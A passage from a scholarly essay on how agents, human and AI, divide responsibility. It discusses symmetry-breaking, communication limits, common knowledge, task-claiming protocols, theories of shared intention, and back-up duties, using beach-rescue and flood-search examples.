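A copy that knows it is number 1 still has no reason to prefer A to B. Dai's solution is for both copies to adopt the same rule: choose A if your number is 1, and otherwise choose B. The opposite rule would work just as well, so the copies still have to choose between the two rules. But now they only need to make the same choice, which they can expect to do because they reason alike. Agents who reason differently would need a convention or some other common source for the rule.

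Agents with nothing to distinguish them can use randomness to tell themselves apart. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, trained agents that all run the same program to play a game in which two players score only if they choose different actions. Each agent draws a random number that the others can see and that serves as its temporary name. The order of the numbers determines how much attention each agent pays to the others. The agents learn in training how to use the numbers. They succeeded every time, while agents running a shared deterministic program stayed near 50%.

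A single coin that everybody can see will not separate agents who are otherwise identical, because they all see the same result. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker, 2021) proves that anonymous computers that communicate by posting on a common board can eventually choose a leader if and only if at least one of them has a source of randomness that it shares with no other.

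Computers that seem independent do not always generate independent random numbers. Fraigniaud and colleagues cite a finding that more than 250,000 supposedly independent devices had generated the same "random" security keys. Copies of an AI agent that draw their random numbers from the same starting value could likewise fail to make different choices.

A shared random signal can replace a standing assignment only if it treats the agents differently. It can name one of them, as drawing lots does, but only if they already have names. Or it can show them different things, as a traffic light shows green to one road and red to the other. Without such a signal, the agents need a mark that distinguishes them and a common rule for reading it. An authority doesn't have to supply either, but appointing a lifeguard provides both, because everyone on the beach already knows what a lifeguard is supposed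 to do. The agents in DivvyBench had no shared understanding of what a Leader does with eight coloured balls.

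## What communication can settle, and what it leaves

So far Ann and Ben have had to choose without talking, but on a real beach one of them can shout "I'll go". Probably the strongest argument against assigning responsibility in advance is that agents who know the facts and want the same thing can decide who does what when the need arises.

With the values in the rescue table, the shout works. If Ben believes it, he expects 10 from staying and 2 from swimming, so he stays. If he stays, Ann gets 10 by swimming and nothing by staying, so she has reason to do what she said. She also gains nothing by misleading him, since they both want the swimmer out of the water alive. Ben must take "I'll go" to mean that Ann will go, but a history of truthful speech gives him grounds for that, as Lewis argued against Hodgson.

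Ann's shout makes her publicly responsible for this rescue, though it tells Ben nothing new about the current or her stamina. It is an assignment that she makes herself, just before acting on it, and that lapses when the rescue is over. (Whether she has also committed herself to Ben, so that he could complain if she turned back, depends on what agreements do.) Talking therefore does not get rid of assignment. The remaining disagreement is about whether a community should have standing assignments or let agents make them as needed.

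### What perfect communication would achieve

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, worked out the most that communication could achieve. In their model, team members share a single goal. Each observes part of the situation, sends messages and then acts. Messages arrive instantly and correctly, and everyone knows this. In the most favorable version, sending them also carries no penalty.

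In that version, the agents do at least as well by reporting everything they observe as by keeping quiet or lying. If they share everything, they can work out what each of them would have done had some kept quiet or lied, and then do the same. Once everyone has reported, they all have the same information, so their problem is the same as that of a single decision-maker who receives all their observations and controls all their actions.

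Free communication makes planning much easier. In general, deciding whether a team has a plan that reaches a given score is NEXP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. With free communication it is PSPACE-complete, so a computer can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Planning for one agent with imperfect sensors is equally hard.

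The gain comes from pooling information, however, and Ann and Ben have nothing to pool. Pynadath and Tambe also prove that if every agent can already observe the whole state of the world, the planning problem is about as easy as it would be for one fully informed agent, whether or not the agents communicate. Fully informed agents may still need to talk, because the theorem is about whether a good plan for the whole team exists and doesn't settle which of the two equally good plans Ann and Ben will each pick.

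Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) examines teams whose members share all their goals and can observe the whole state of the world. Such a team still has to choose among equally good joint plans, because if each agent carries out its part of a different plan, the combination may be worse than any of the plans. Boutilier discusses having a designer impose a convention for choosing and having the agents learn one from experience. A convention might, for instance, rank the agents and favor the plan in which the highest-ranked one does a particular task.

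Ann or Ben can break the tie by saying "I'll go," because that announces a choice. Reporting their observations would not break it, because their reports would be identical. But unlike the messages in the model, real messages take time and can cross or get lost, and somebody has to listen to them.

### Organizing during an emergency

*Lifeguard Effectiveness* (Branche and Stewart, 2001), a report for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, cites observations of how people drown at beaches without surf. Adults who cannot swim and are out of their depth can usually struggle at the surface for about 60 seconds, and small children may go under in as little as 20. Drowning people can rarely shout or wave, so somebody has to be watching. Fully informed onlookers would notice at once, but if they spent ten seconds deciding who should go, they would use up half the time a small child may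 have.

Hunziker, Tschan and colleagues (2009), in *Hands-on time during cardiopulmonary resuscitation is affected by the process of teambuilding*, measured how much hands-on time teams lose when they have to organize on the spot. They put 100 teams of three doctors through a simulated cardiac arrest. In half of the teams, all three doctors were with the patient when his heart stopped, while in the other half, one doctor was there and the other two joined within 20 seconds.

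| | Together beforehand | Formed during the arrest |
|---|---|---|
| **Time spent on chest compressions or defibrillation, in the first 180 seconds** | 124 seconds | 93 seconds |
| **Time until the first defibrillation** | 67 seconds | 107 seconds |
| **Remarks assigning someone a task, in the first three minutes** | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| **All remarks, in the first three minutes** | 43.8 | 42.6 |

Both kinds of team spoke about equally often, but the teams that formed during the arrest asked more questions, such as what to do next, and gave fewer directions. Late arrival presumably explains part of the difference, since two of the three doctors missed the first few seconds and had not heard the patient's history. It is unlikely to explain the whole 40-second delay in defibrillation.

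In the experiment by Hunziker and colleagues, the doctors in the faster teams had a few minutes together before the arrest and organized themselves, without the researchers assigning any roles. The experiment is therefore good evidence for organizing early, but it does not show that someone outside the team has to do it.

### Who speaks first

Ann and Ben may both shout "I'll go" at the same moment. Each then has a reason to stay and a reason to swim, so the shouts haven't settled who goes. The same is true if both then reply "No, you go". Choosing who speaks first requires breaking the same kind of tie as choosing who swims. Two identical agents with no source of randomness would keep speaking at the same time, like the computers in Angluin's ring.

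Talking still helps Ann and Ben, because if both offer at once while they are on the sand, they lose only time and can try again, as the volunteers in Itai and Rodeh's procedure do. If each speaks up with probability one half in each round, they need two rounds on average to decide. If a round takes two seconds, the chance that they are still undecided after ten seconds is 1/32, or about 3%.

They could do even better if each called out a random number from 1 to 1,000 and whoever had the higher number went in. One round would settle the matter 999 times out of 1,000. But both methods require Ann and Ben to share a rule before the emergency, either that a lone speaker goes in or that the person with the higher number does. They could hardly negotiate the rule while the swimmer struggled, and if they tried, they would first have to settle whose proposal to adopt.

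### Messages that may not arrive

Ben may not hear Ann over the wind. The coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray introduced in 1978, shows how much trouble an unreliable channel can cause. Halpern and Moses used it in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990) to study what groups can know.

Two divisions of an army are on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. If both attack at once they will win, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet, and they can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. Neither general will attack unless sure that the other will too.

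General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. But A does not know that it arrived, so A will not attack. B realizes this and sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives. B does not know whether A received it, and A would not attack without it, so B will not attack either. A can acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A will not know whether that message arrived, so both generals keep waiting even though every message has been delivered.

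Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough:

1. If no message arrives, B knows nothing of the plan, so the generals cannot attack together.
2. Suppose that *k* delivered messages are not enough but *k* + 1 are.
3. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
4. The generals attack only together, so the other general must attack even if the last message does not arrive.
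5. The last message therefore makes no difference, and *k* messages would have been enough after all, which contradicts the second step.

Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of common knowledge. If a procedure guarantees that the generals only ever attack together, then whenever they attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. But each message adds at most one level of knowledge. When the first arrives, B knows about the plan, and when the second arrives, A knows that B knows. Common knowledge requires every level, so no finite number of messages can produce it. More generally, they show that when messages can fail to arrive, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would have become so without any messages.

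Even guaranteed delivery may not produce common knowledge. Suppose a message arrives either instantly or after exactly one second, and does not include the time it was sent. The sender must wait a second to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver cannot tell how long the message took, so he must wait a second after it arrives to be sure that the sender knows he has it. Each further round of "she knows that he knows" takes another second, so the process never finishes. If they share a clock and the message includes the words "sent at noon", its sending is common knowledge one second after noon.

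These results give standing assignments an advantage, because people can have common knowledge of them without exchanging messages. Belonging to the same community can be enough, as it is for licensed drivers, who have common knowledge of what a red light means. Halpern and Moses compare this to information that a designer puts into computers before they join a network. If everyone who comes to the beach already knows who the lifeguard is, they don't have to tell each other over the wind.

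But the results rule out a guarantee, and most agents can manage without one. Halpern and Moses point out that common knowledge is necessary only for very strict kinds of coordination, such as acting at exactly the same moment. The generals could easily arrange that if one attacks, the other very probably will too. For example, A could send three messengers, each with a 90% chance of getting through regardless of what happens to the others, and attack at dawn whether or not any arrive. A would then fight alone one time in a thousand.

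A missed message does less harm in the rescue because Ann does not need Ben's help. Suppose Ben hears her with probability 0.95 and swims if he doesn't hear her. If she dives in without waiting for a reply, the expected value is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6, close to the best possible 10. If she waited until it was common knowledge that she was going, she would never go.

### A thousand agents

A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten agents make 45 pairs and 1,000 agents make 499,500. If one of the thousand coordinates and the others talk only to it, they need 999 links.

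Agents seldom need to talk to everyone individually, so the number of pairs overstates the problem. Ann can shout to the whole beach at once. But listening also takes time. If each of 1,000 agents broadcasts one message, each has 999 messages to take in, or 999,000 readings altogether. For AI agents, this uses computing time that they could have spent on the task.

A coordinator spares the others most of this reading, but all 999 links end at that one agent, which can become a bottleneck. The group also has to choose the coordinator, and if all thousand agents are equally suitable, it faces the same kind of tie as when choosing a rescuer. But it can choose a coordinator before anything urgent happens and then use the same one for many tasks.

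### Announcing a task and inviting bids

Computer scientists have designed protocols, or fixed procedures for exchanging messages, that let agents divide work without a permanent coordinator. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, describes one that resembles the way firms bid for contracts:

1. An agent with a task to hand out announces it. The announcement briefly describes the task and specifies who may bid, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes.
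2. Each agent that receives the announcement checks whether it is eligible and ranks the task against others on offer.
3. An agent with nothing else to do bids for the task it ranks highest and describes its relevant abilities.
4. The agent that announced the task, now its manager, compares the bids. It can award the contract as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives, or wait until the deadline.
5. The winner, called the contractor, does the work and reports the result. It may also split the task and announce the parts, which makes it a manager in turn.

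The manager and contractor roles last only as long as the contract, and an agent can manage one task while working on another. If a contractor fails, the manager can announce the task again.

Smith tried the protocol in a simulated network that mapped vehicle traffic. Some computers could process a lot of data but had no sensors. These acted as managers, and each announced that it needed sensor stations in its area. The stations gave priority to the nearest manager, while the managers selected for a good spread of locations and sensor types. Bidding allowed the assignments to take both sets of criteria into account, although neither side started with all the relevant information.

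Fully informed agents would not need most of these messages. In Smith's protocol, a manager that knows which agent is suitable can skip the announcement and bids and send that agent the contract directly. If managers had unlimited knowledge, they could award every contract this way. When several contractors were equally suitable, the manager would still have to choose one and inform it, but this is easy because only the manager chooses.

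Deciding who the manager should be is harder. In Smith's network, the manager is normally the agent that generated the task. On the beach, everyone sees the task at once, and any of several hundred onlookers could announce it. The swimmer is the natural person to announce it but can rarely call out.

The protocol can also give one agent too much work. In Smith's version, bids are binding and an agent can have several outstanding, so it may win more than one contract and have to queue the extras. Letting winners refuse would take more messages, and limiting each agent to one bid at a time would leave some idle while they waited for an answer. The delay from queuing may be acceptable when agents are processing traffic data, but it would not be when a swimmer needs rescuing.

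### Claiming a task in a shared record

Agents can do without a manager if they share a record that accepts only one claim for each task. Anthropic, an AI company, described a simple example in February 2026, in which several copies of its model Claude work on the same software project. They share a store of files through git, a program that keeps track of changes. The procedure is as follows:

1. An agent chooses a task and writes a small text file, named after the task, in a folder of current tasks.
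2. It sends this file to the shared store as its claim.
3. If another agent has already claimed the task, git's synchronization blocks the new claim, and the agent has to choose a different task.
4. An agent whose claim succeeds does the work, merges the other agents' changes with its own and sends the result to the store.

This works even for identical agents. If two copies choose the same task at the same moment, the store still accepts one claim first and refuses the other. The copies then have different information, because only one of them has the task. They don't need names, random numbers or a prior ranking. The Leader and the Follower had no such difference to act on after a collision.

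A shared record also avoids much of the generals' difficulty. An agent needs to know only that the store has accepted its claim, not that the other agents have heard about it, because the store will reject any competing claim made later. A beach could get the same effect with a single rescue float on a hook and a rule that only the person holding it enters the water.

The first agent to claim a task gets it, even if another agent would do it better. This is harmless when the agents are equally suitable but may be wasteful otherwise. The list of tasks also has to divide the work sensibly. If one agent claims "repair the login page" and another claims "repair the password form", the record will accept both claims, and the agents may still undo each other's work. Nor does the method prevent conflicts with an agent that starts work without checking the record, so the agents need a standing rule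 about using it even though they have no standing assignments.

### When agents can wait until the need arises

Two neighbours who want to collect a housebound friend's prescription hardly need a standing assignment. They have all morning, and one phone call will settle who goes. If they both call at once, they can try again, and if a message gets lost, the worst likely result is a wasted trip. Talk works well here because there is plenty of time, few people are involved and a mistake does little harm. With more agents it can still work if they have a shared record or some other accepted way to rank competing offers.

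On a crowded beach, a few seconds may matter, hundreds of people might offer to help, and two rescuers may do worse than one. Any one of these would make it risky to rely on talk alone, and together they make a strong case for appointing someone beforehand. But the town then has to pay a lifeguard even when nobody is in trouble. Branche and Stewart put the pay and benefits of a full-time beach lifeguard in Hawaii, Southern California and South Florida at $26,500 to $32,000 a year. Where few people swim, a town might reasonably rely on whoever happens to be there.

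People also have a good reason to delay an assignment, because they will know more later. When someone is in trouble, they can see who is closest and who is too tired to swim. Agents who knew everything about the present but not the future would have the same reason to wait. If they also knew everything about future emergencies, they would learn nothing by waiting. They could decide who should handle each emergency while they still had time to talk, and those decisions would be standing assignments.

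## Shared plans that divide responsibility as work proceeds

Agents who cannot foresee everything can divide a job provisionally and change the division as they learn more. To do this, they need a shared plan, which is a set of linked intentions by which they act together and settle who does what.

Suppose a flood has damaged eight houses, and Ann and Ben are searching them for people trapped inside. Ann takes houses 1 to 4 and Ben takes houses 5 to 8. In house 2, Ann finds a man who is bleeding badly, and she has to stay and press on the wound until an ambulance comes. Houses 3 and 4 still need searching, but Ann can no longer search them.

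| | Who is responsible for what | What somebody has to say |
|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | Ann for houses 1–4, Ben for houses 5–8 | Which houses each of them will take |
| **Ann finds the man** | Ann for the man, Ben for houses 5–8, nobody in particular for houses 3 and 4 | That Ann is staying in house 2 and has not searched 3 or 4 |
| **The division changes** | Ann for the man, Ben for houses 3–8 | That Ben will search 3 and 4 after he finishes 8 |
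| **Ben finishes** | Ann for the man | That Ben has searched all the remaining houses |

The plan still involves assigned responsibility, since at almost every stage Ann and Ben both know who is responsible for which houses. But they make the assignments themselves and can change them. The second row is the difficult case, because nobody is responsible for two of the houses. Theories of joint agency differ in how they explain why Ann should call Ben at that point, and why Ben should care about houses he was never responsible for.

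### Bratman's conditions for a shared intention

The philosopher Michael Bratman bases his account of acting together on how individuals plan. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) describes deciding to visit his sister in Boston next month. The decision gives him a reason to buy a ticket and rules out a trip to Paris, but he can leave until later how to get from the airport to her house. The plan is partial, and to be rational as he fills it in, he has to find the means in time, keep his plans consistent with each other, and not reopen the decision without new information.

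Two people share an intention, Bratman argues, if their individual plans connect in the right way. Applied to the search, his five conditions are:

1. Ann and Ben each intend that they search the houses together.
2. Each intends that they do so partly because of the other's intention. (In Bratman's example, this rules out getting a companion to Boston by throwing him into the trunk of the car.)
3. Each intends that they do so through subplans that mesh, meaning that it is possible to carry out both, and by responding to each other in ways that keep the search on course.
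4. Each will keep this intention if the other does, and only if the other does, other things being equal.
5. All of this is out in the open between them.

Bratman claims only that these conditions are sufficient, so people might act together without meeting them. The subplans do not have to mesh from the beginning. Bratman points out in a set of lecture slides that people can intend their subplans to mesh before the subplans actually do, and that this intention gives them a framework for bargaining over the details.

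When Ann has to stay with the man, their subplans no longer cover all the houses. She still intends that the two of them search all eight, so she needs some means of getting houses 3 and 4 searched. The obvious means is to have Ben search them, but he can't do that unless he knows they still need searching. On Bratman's account, this is enough to explain why she should call him, since saying nothing would be irrational given what she intends.

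Whether she also wrongs Ben is a separate question for Bratman. He thinks people who act together often have obligations to each other, for instance because one has given an assurance or deliberately led the other to rely on her. But he thinks people can also act together without such obligations. His example is a string quartet whose members have all been reading Ayn Rand and insist that they owe each other nothing. They can still play well together, because each intends that they play the piece and adjusts to the others.

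### Gilbert's joint commitment

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks obligations are part of acting together. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022), she imagines José and Marta walking to the bank together. If José suddenly stops, Marta can demand an explanation and rebuke him, but it isn't obvious that a bystander could. Gilbert concludes that José owes it to Marta to keep walking.

She attributes this to their joint commitment. In the basic case, people form one when each openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the others, and this is common knowledge among them. They are then committed to pursuing the goal "as a body", which means acting so that together they resemble a single agent with that goal. Unless they have some other understanding, none of them can cancel it alone.

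Ann therefore cannot release herself from houses 3 and 4 just by deciding to. If she were only tired, she would need Ben's agreement, and he could tell her to carry on. She can still be right to stay with the bleeding man, because Gilbert separates what partners owe each other from what they should do all things considered. Gilbert also observes that people who are unable to go on usually just say so. Ann can tell Ben that she has to stay without asking his permission.

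The obligations Gilbert describes differ from Goodin's distributed general duties in their source. A lifeguard's duty comes from everyone's duty to the swimmer, while Ann's obligation to Ben comes from their joint commitment and would exist even if their goal were bad. On Gilbert's view, two burglars owe each other their parts in the burglary, although morally neither should take part.

The joint commitment leaves the division of work open. If your partner has just painted a wall that needs one coat, you shouldn't paint it again, but the two of you can negotiate who does which wall. Gilbert also allows people to commit themselves in advance to whatever one of them decides. Ann and Ben could agree at the start that Ben will redistribute the houses if necessary. Ben would then have a standing responsibility for deciding, while the assignment of houses could change.

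Bratman doubts that the obligations are as general as Gilbert supposes. He asks whether people would owe each other anything if one had coerced or deceived the other into taking part, or if they walked together only for a moment. Gilbert can reply that saying José owes Marta something means only that she has the standing to demand it, and implies no moral approval. The dispute matters little to Ann and Ben while both want everybody out of the houses, because Bratman's conditions already give Ann a reason to call, but it matters more if one of them would rather be somewhere else.

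### Intending to act and intending that a partner succeed

Designers of cooperative software need more detail than "subplans that mesh", because a program needs to determine what each agent must know and do. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, supply much of this detail in a formal theory called SharedPlans. In their main example, Kate and Dan make dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make the dessert together.

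The theory depends on a distinction between *intending to* do something and *intending that* something be the case. An agent can intend to do only its own acts, and such an intention commits it to working out how to do them and eventually to doing them. An agent can also intend that its partner be able to do her part. This does not commit the agent to working out how she will do it, but it prevents the agent from knowingly adopting conflicting intentions and leads it to consider helping. For example, if Kate intends that her partner be able to make lasagna, and every recipe requires their only lasagna pan, she cannot knowingly plan to use the pan for her appetizer at the same time.

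A group has a full SharedPlan when it meets the following conditions. (Mutual belief is like common knowledge, except that the beliefs may be false.)

1. The members mutually believe that each of them intends that the group do the job.
2. They mutually believe that a particular recipe, meaning a set of steps with constraints on them, is a way of doing it.
3. For each step, some member intends to do it and has a complete plan for it, or a subgroup has a full SharedPlan for it.
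4. The other members mutually believe that whoever is doing the step has such a plan and is able to carry it out, and they intend that it be able to.

The members do not have to know the details of each other's steps. Ben has to believe that Ann can search house 3, but he doesn't have to know which room she will start with.

A partial SharedPlan can have gaps in the recipe or in the plans for individual steps, and some steps may have no one assigned to them. But Grosz and Kraus require a group with a partial plan to have a full plan for completing it. A team can therefore have a shared plan before it decides who will search house 4, as long as it has settled how to decide.

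When Ann finds the man, the plan becomes partial again. She and Ben both consider adopting the intention that somebody search houses 3 and 4. At first it is only a potential intention, because they have not checked whether it conflicts with their other intentions. Once Ben adopts it, he has to consider how to fulfill it, perhaps by searching the houses himself or persuading someone else to. If he decides to search them, he forms an intention to do so and tells Ann enough for her to believe that he can.

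This is close to Goodin's view that the group as a whole has a duty to see that an unassigned job gets done. Grosz and Kraus describe states of mind rather than moral duties, but their theory shows how responsibility could pass from the group to one member without an outsider assigning it.

Ben could also contract the work out by asking a neighbor to search the two houses. Giving somebody a task is not enough to make her part of the shared plan, because the theory distinguishes a contractor from a partner by what each intends. Ann and Ben intend that the neighbor succeed, but she need not intend that they succeed in the whole search. She might finish house 4 and go home without asking whether anyone needs help in house 5.

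The theory also limits how much partners help each other. A member considers helping if it believes that doing so would reduce its own costs in the joint activity enough to be worthwhile. Grosz and Kraus acknowledge that a more charitable agent would also count its partners' costs. In their cooking example, Dan might chop an extra onion for Kate while chopping onions for the lasagna.

### When a partner may stop

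The SharedPlans theory explains how a group finds someone to do each step. A theory by Hector Levesque, Philip Cohen and José Nunes is more explicit about when an agent may stop. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts ordinary traffic, where signs and rules coordinate drivers who are not a team, with a convoy, where the drivers go somewhere together.

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, use a convoy to show that individual intentions are not enough to keep two agents acting together. One driver leads another, who does not know the way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If the leader makes an unexpected turn, the follower may conclude that the leader is lost and make other plans. If the follower pulls over with car trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way and drive on.

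To prevent this, Levesque and colleagues define a joint persistent goal. Two agents have a joint persistent goal *p*, which they hold for some reason *q*, when:

1. They mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want it to become true.
3. Each has *p* at least as a weak goal, and this continues until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that it never will be, or that *q* no longer holds.

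An agent has *p* as a weak goal if it is still pursuing *p*, or if it has concluded that *p* is already true or impossible and wants that conclusion to become mutual belief. An agent that privately reaches either conclusion therefore stops working on the goal but is still committed to telling its partner. The partner can keep working in the meantime because it can count on being told if the work has become pointless. It is not permitted to stop merely because it suspects that the other agent has stopped.

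If Ann learns that the man in house 2 was the only person missing, she has to tell Ben, who would otherwise go on entering damaged houses for nothing. If other people may still be trapped, however, the goal of searching all eight houses is neither achieved nor impossible, so a joint commitment to that goal alone would not require her to call him. But they can no longer divide the search so that she takes houses 1 to 4 and Ben takes the rest. She has to report this if they are jointly committed to the division as well as the goal. Partners who want to hear about such changes therefore need to commit to a plan as well as an outcome.

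Levesque and colleagues assume that agents can always reach the necessary mutual belief, but Halpern and Moses's results about the generals suggest that they cannot if messages may fail to arrive. In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) argue that requiring mutual belief is too strong. They give an example of joint behavior without common belief, and show that a variant called action-stamped common belief is in a sense necessary and sufficient for joint behavior. This variant concerns what the agents believe when they act, and they need not act at the same time.

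### STEAM and the helicopters that waited

Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, turned these theories into a working system called STEAM. He had been developing software pilots for simulated attack helicopters, which flew in companies of up to eight in military training exercises. The programmers had written coordination rules in advance for particular situations. In exercises in 1995 and 1996, the rules broke down in ways that nobody had anticipated:

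- A scout flying ahead of its company crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report.
- The orders on another occasion failed to make anyone the scout, and again the company waited.
- A commander broke off an engagement and flew home without telling its company, which stayed behind at the battle position.
- A pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but did not report it, so the company planned an unnecessary detour around it.

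The first two failures show a weakness of assignments that cover only what is supposed to happen. The waiting pilots were right to leave the scouting to the scout, but they had no way to tell that they no longer had a scout.

STEAM adds 283 general rules for teamwork, based mainly on joint persistent goals. Before a joint activity starts, the leader asks the other members to commit, and they confirm that they do. Each agent keeps its own record of what the team mutually believes, and a joint activity can end only through a change to this record. An agent that privately discovers that the activity is over or has become irrelevant therefore has to consider telling the others before it leaves. The search, for example, would become irrelevant if the fire service took it over.

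The designers also specify how the members' roles combine. An activity may need every role, or only one of several, or one role may depend on another. If losing a role makes the activity impossible, the team looks for a substitute in four steps:

1. Find the members that are able to take over the role.
2. Exclude any whose existing commitments are already critical to the team.
3. Announce the substitution.
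4. Have the substitute drop any less important commitments that conflict with the new role.

The search shows a limitation of this procedure. All the houses need searching, so Ben's part is as critical as Ann's. Read literally, the second step excludes him, although he could easily search houses 3 and 4 after finishing his own. With no substitute, the team would declare complete failure, which for the helicopters meant flying home. The designers would have to add a rule that let Ben do the two parts in turn. A third rescuer in reserve could take over at once, but with two in reserve, they would need some way to choose between them.

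Telling partners everything can be expensive, so STEAM weighs the cost of a message against the risk of silence. Let τ be the probability that the team does not already share the information, *C*ₘ the cost of the resulting confusion and *C* the cost of sending a message. An agent reports that an activity has ended only if τ × *C*ₘ > *C*. If there is a 10% chance that Ben doesn't know something, and his not knowing would cost 50, a message is worth sending if it costs less than 5. (STEAM itself uses only rough values such as "low" and "high".)

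Tambe tested the rule with four-helicopter teams in six versions of a mission. The team that weighed the drawbacks of reporting and of silence completed all six. A team that always reported did too, but it sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. A team that reported only when silence would be very harmful failed, and in the ordinary version it got stuck on the way to the battle position.

This is good evidence for selective reporting. The evidence that flexible roles are better than fixed ones is less direct. Tambe reports that STEAM avoided almost all the earlier failures in benchmark runs, but he designed it with those failures in mind. When the only scout crashes, for example, STEAM cannot repair the mission, but the company flies home instead of waiting forever as it did under the earlier program.

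STEAM has no procedure for negotiating disagreements, so it also relies on a standing assignment of leadership, and the other members follow the leader's choice of activity. The team can change who scouts during a mission because it has settled beforehand whose proposals to follow.

### Whether agents with unlimited knowledge need plans

Bratman explains that people's plans are partial because their minds and knowledge are limited. This might suggest that planning only compensates for those limits, and that agents without such limits could do whatever was best at each moment without planning.

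Much of the apparatus would become unnecessary. Agents who knew every relevant fact would not search the houses, because they would already know who was inside. If it were also common knowledge that they knew every fact, each fact would be common knowledge too, and nobody would have to report that a goal was achieved or impossible. In STEAM's rule, τ would be zero, so reporting would never be worthwhile.

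Their plans would not have to be partial either. Even agents who did not know what was in the houses could plan for every possibility if they had unlimited time to think. If each of the eight houses may or may not contain someone who needs a rescuer to stay, there are 2⁸ = 256 cases, and more if the order of discovery matters. Ann and Ben could settle beforehand who would do what in each case. They would then have a complete set of standing assignments, so removing their mental limits would not have removed the need for assignment.

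Bratman's remark about limits explains why plans have gaps, but not why people who act together need to settle anything. Suppose Ann and Ben know that one person is trapped in house 2 and another in house 7, that each needs one rescuer, and that they can both reach either house equally quickly. Neither knows which house the other will choose. This is the same kind of tie as on the beach, so more facts will not break it. Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance, like Boutilier, point out in *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability* that a team may have several plans that would work but are incompatible with each other, and be unable to choose parts that fit together.

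Unlimited computing power would not help much either. Grosz and Kraus consider two ways for partners to be sure of detecting every conflict between their plans. They could constantly tell each other everything, or each could work out all the ways the other might act. Grosz and Kraus reject the second method partly because of the computation, but also because avoiding every possible conflict would leave an agent with few options. If Ann avoided both houses because Ben might go to either, she could not rescue anybody, so she needs to know which one he has chosen.

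STEAM handles the same problem by having an agent estimate, before it starts a joint activity, the probability γ that its teammates are not committed to that activity. If γ times the cost of acting without them exceeds the cost of a message, the agent asks them to confirm their commitment. STEAM sets γ high when the agent has picked at random among equally good activities, because its teammates may have picked differently. Full knowledge of the facts would reduce τ (the probability that teammates lack a relevant fact) to zero, but γ would still be high in a tie.

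A further claim is that unlimited agents need settled intentions because others rely on them. Levesque and colleagues argue similarly for ordinary agents that both partners do better by persisting, because the joint effort would collapse if each quit as soon as it had doubts about the other. However, the doubts in the convoy arise because their agents have incomplete and sometimes mistaken beliefs. For fully informed agents, the argument has to rest on uncertainty about choices. If Ben is on his way to house 7 because Ann said she would take house 2, and Ann then changes her mind on her own, someone is left without a rescuer.

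Ann might not need any special persistence to avoid doing that. If thinking takes her no time or effort, she can reconsider at every step, and as long as Ben is heading for house 7, she will conclude each time that she should go to house 2. Unlimited agents lack the reason people have not to keep reopening their decisions, which is that reconsidering takes time and may lead to mistakes. But before either of them has moved, Ann and Ben still need something to break the tie, such as an announcement or an appointment.

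The agents also need to agree on when to abandon a plan. Suppose their chosen plan is worth 10, and then a road reopens, making the reverse plan worth 11. If only one of them switches, both will arrive at the same house, an outcome worth 5. Keeping the old plan and switching to the new one are both equilibria, even though both agents know all the values. Gilbert's requirement that neither cancel alone would keep them on the old plan until they had spoken. Fully informed agents could instead adopt the rule "switch whenever a single better plan appears" and follow it without talking, because they would all see the better plan at once. The same rule would be dangerous for real rescuers, who might hear about the road several minutes apart.

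## Back-up duties and when others may step in

Goodin thinks that once a town appoints Ann as its lifeguard, Ben and the other bathers should stay out of her way during a rescue unless she is clearly and grossly incompetent, and should raise lesser complaints another time.

The bathers still have their general duty to the swimmer, so Goodin gives them a back-up responsibility, which takes effect if the lifeguard fails to act. In his view it makes no difference whether she was unable or unwilling to help. He adds that bathers who want to swim without having to rescue anybody have a duty to appoint a lifeguard.

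### The patient on nobody's list

Goodin gives the example of a hospital patient whom a clerical error left off every doctor's list. No doctor has neglected an assigned task, but Goodin holds that the patient becomes the "residual responsibility" of all the hospital's doctors. The lists only divided up a duty that the staff already had to every patient, so a mistake in the lists cannot cancel it.

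Goodin uses the example to explain what states owe to refugees. States share the responsibility collectively, and no particular state has to take in a particular refugee. But a state may put its own citizens first only on the presumption that everyone else has a protector too. When that presumption is false, he thinks it is wrong for a state to press its citizens' claims strongly against people who have no state to represent them. By the same reasoning, a doctor may concentrate on her own patients only because the other patients have doctors.

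A duty that falls on all the doctors together leaves them in much the same position as the crowd on the beach. But all the doctors can safely report the mistake at the same time. If six doctors phone the admissions desk, five of the calls are unnecessary, but the desk can then put the patient on a single list. Goodin has a similar view of aid to people in badly off countries. He thinks one of our more important duties is to organize politically so that our community as a whole helps, and that we need not each try to do everything ourselves.

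Reporting works only if there is time for somebody to respond. Otherwise the group needs an agent whose job already includes any task missing from the lists. The provider of last resort in United Nations disaster relief is one example.

### Whether assignment lets bystanders off the hook

Goodin worries that giving some people responsibility may excuse the others too easily. Onlookers might stand by while a lifeguard botches a rescue, because saving people is her job. His other example is the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. According to a famous newspaper story, 38 neighbors watched the attacks for more than half an hour and nobody called the police until she was dead. Goodin suggests they thought stopping murders was a job for the police.

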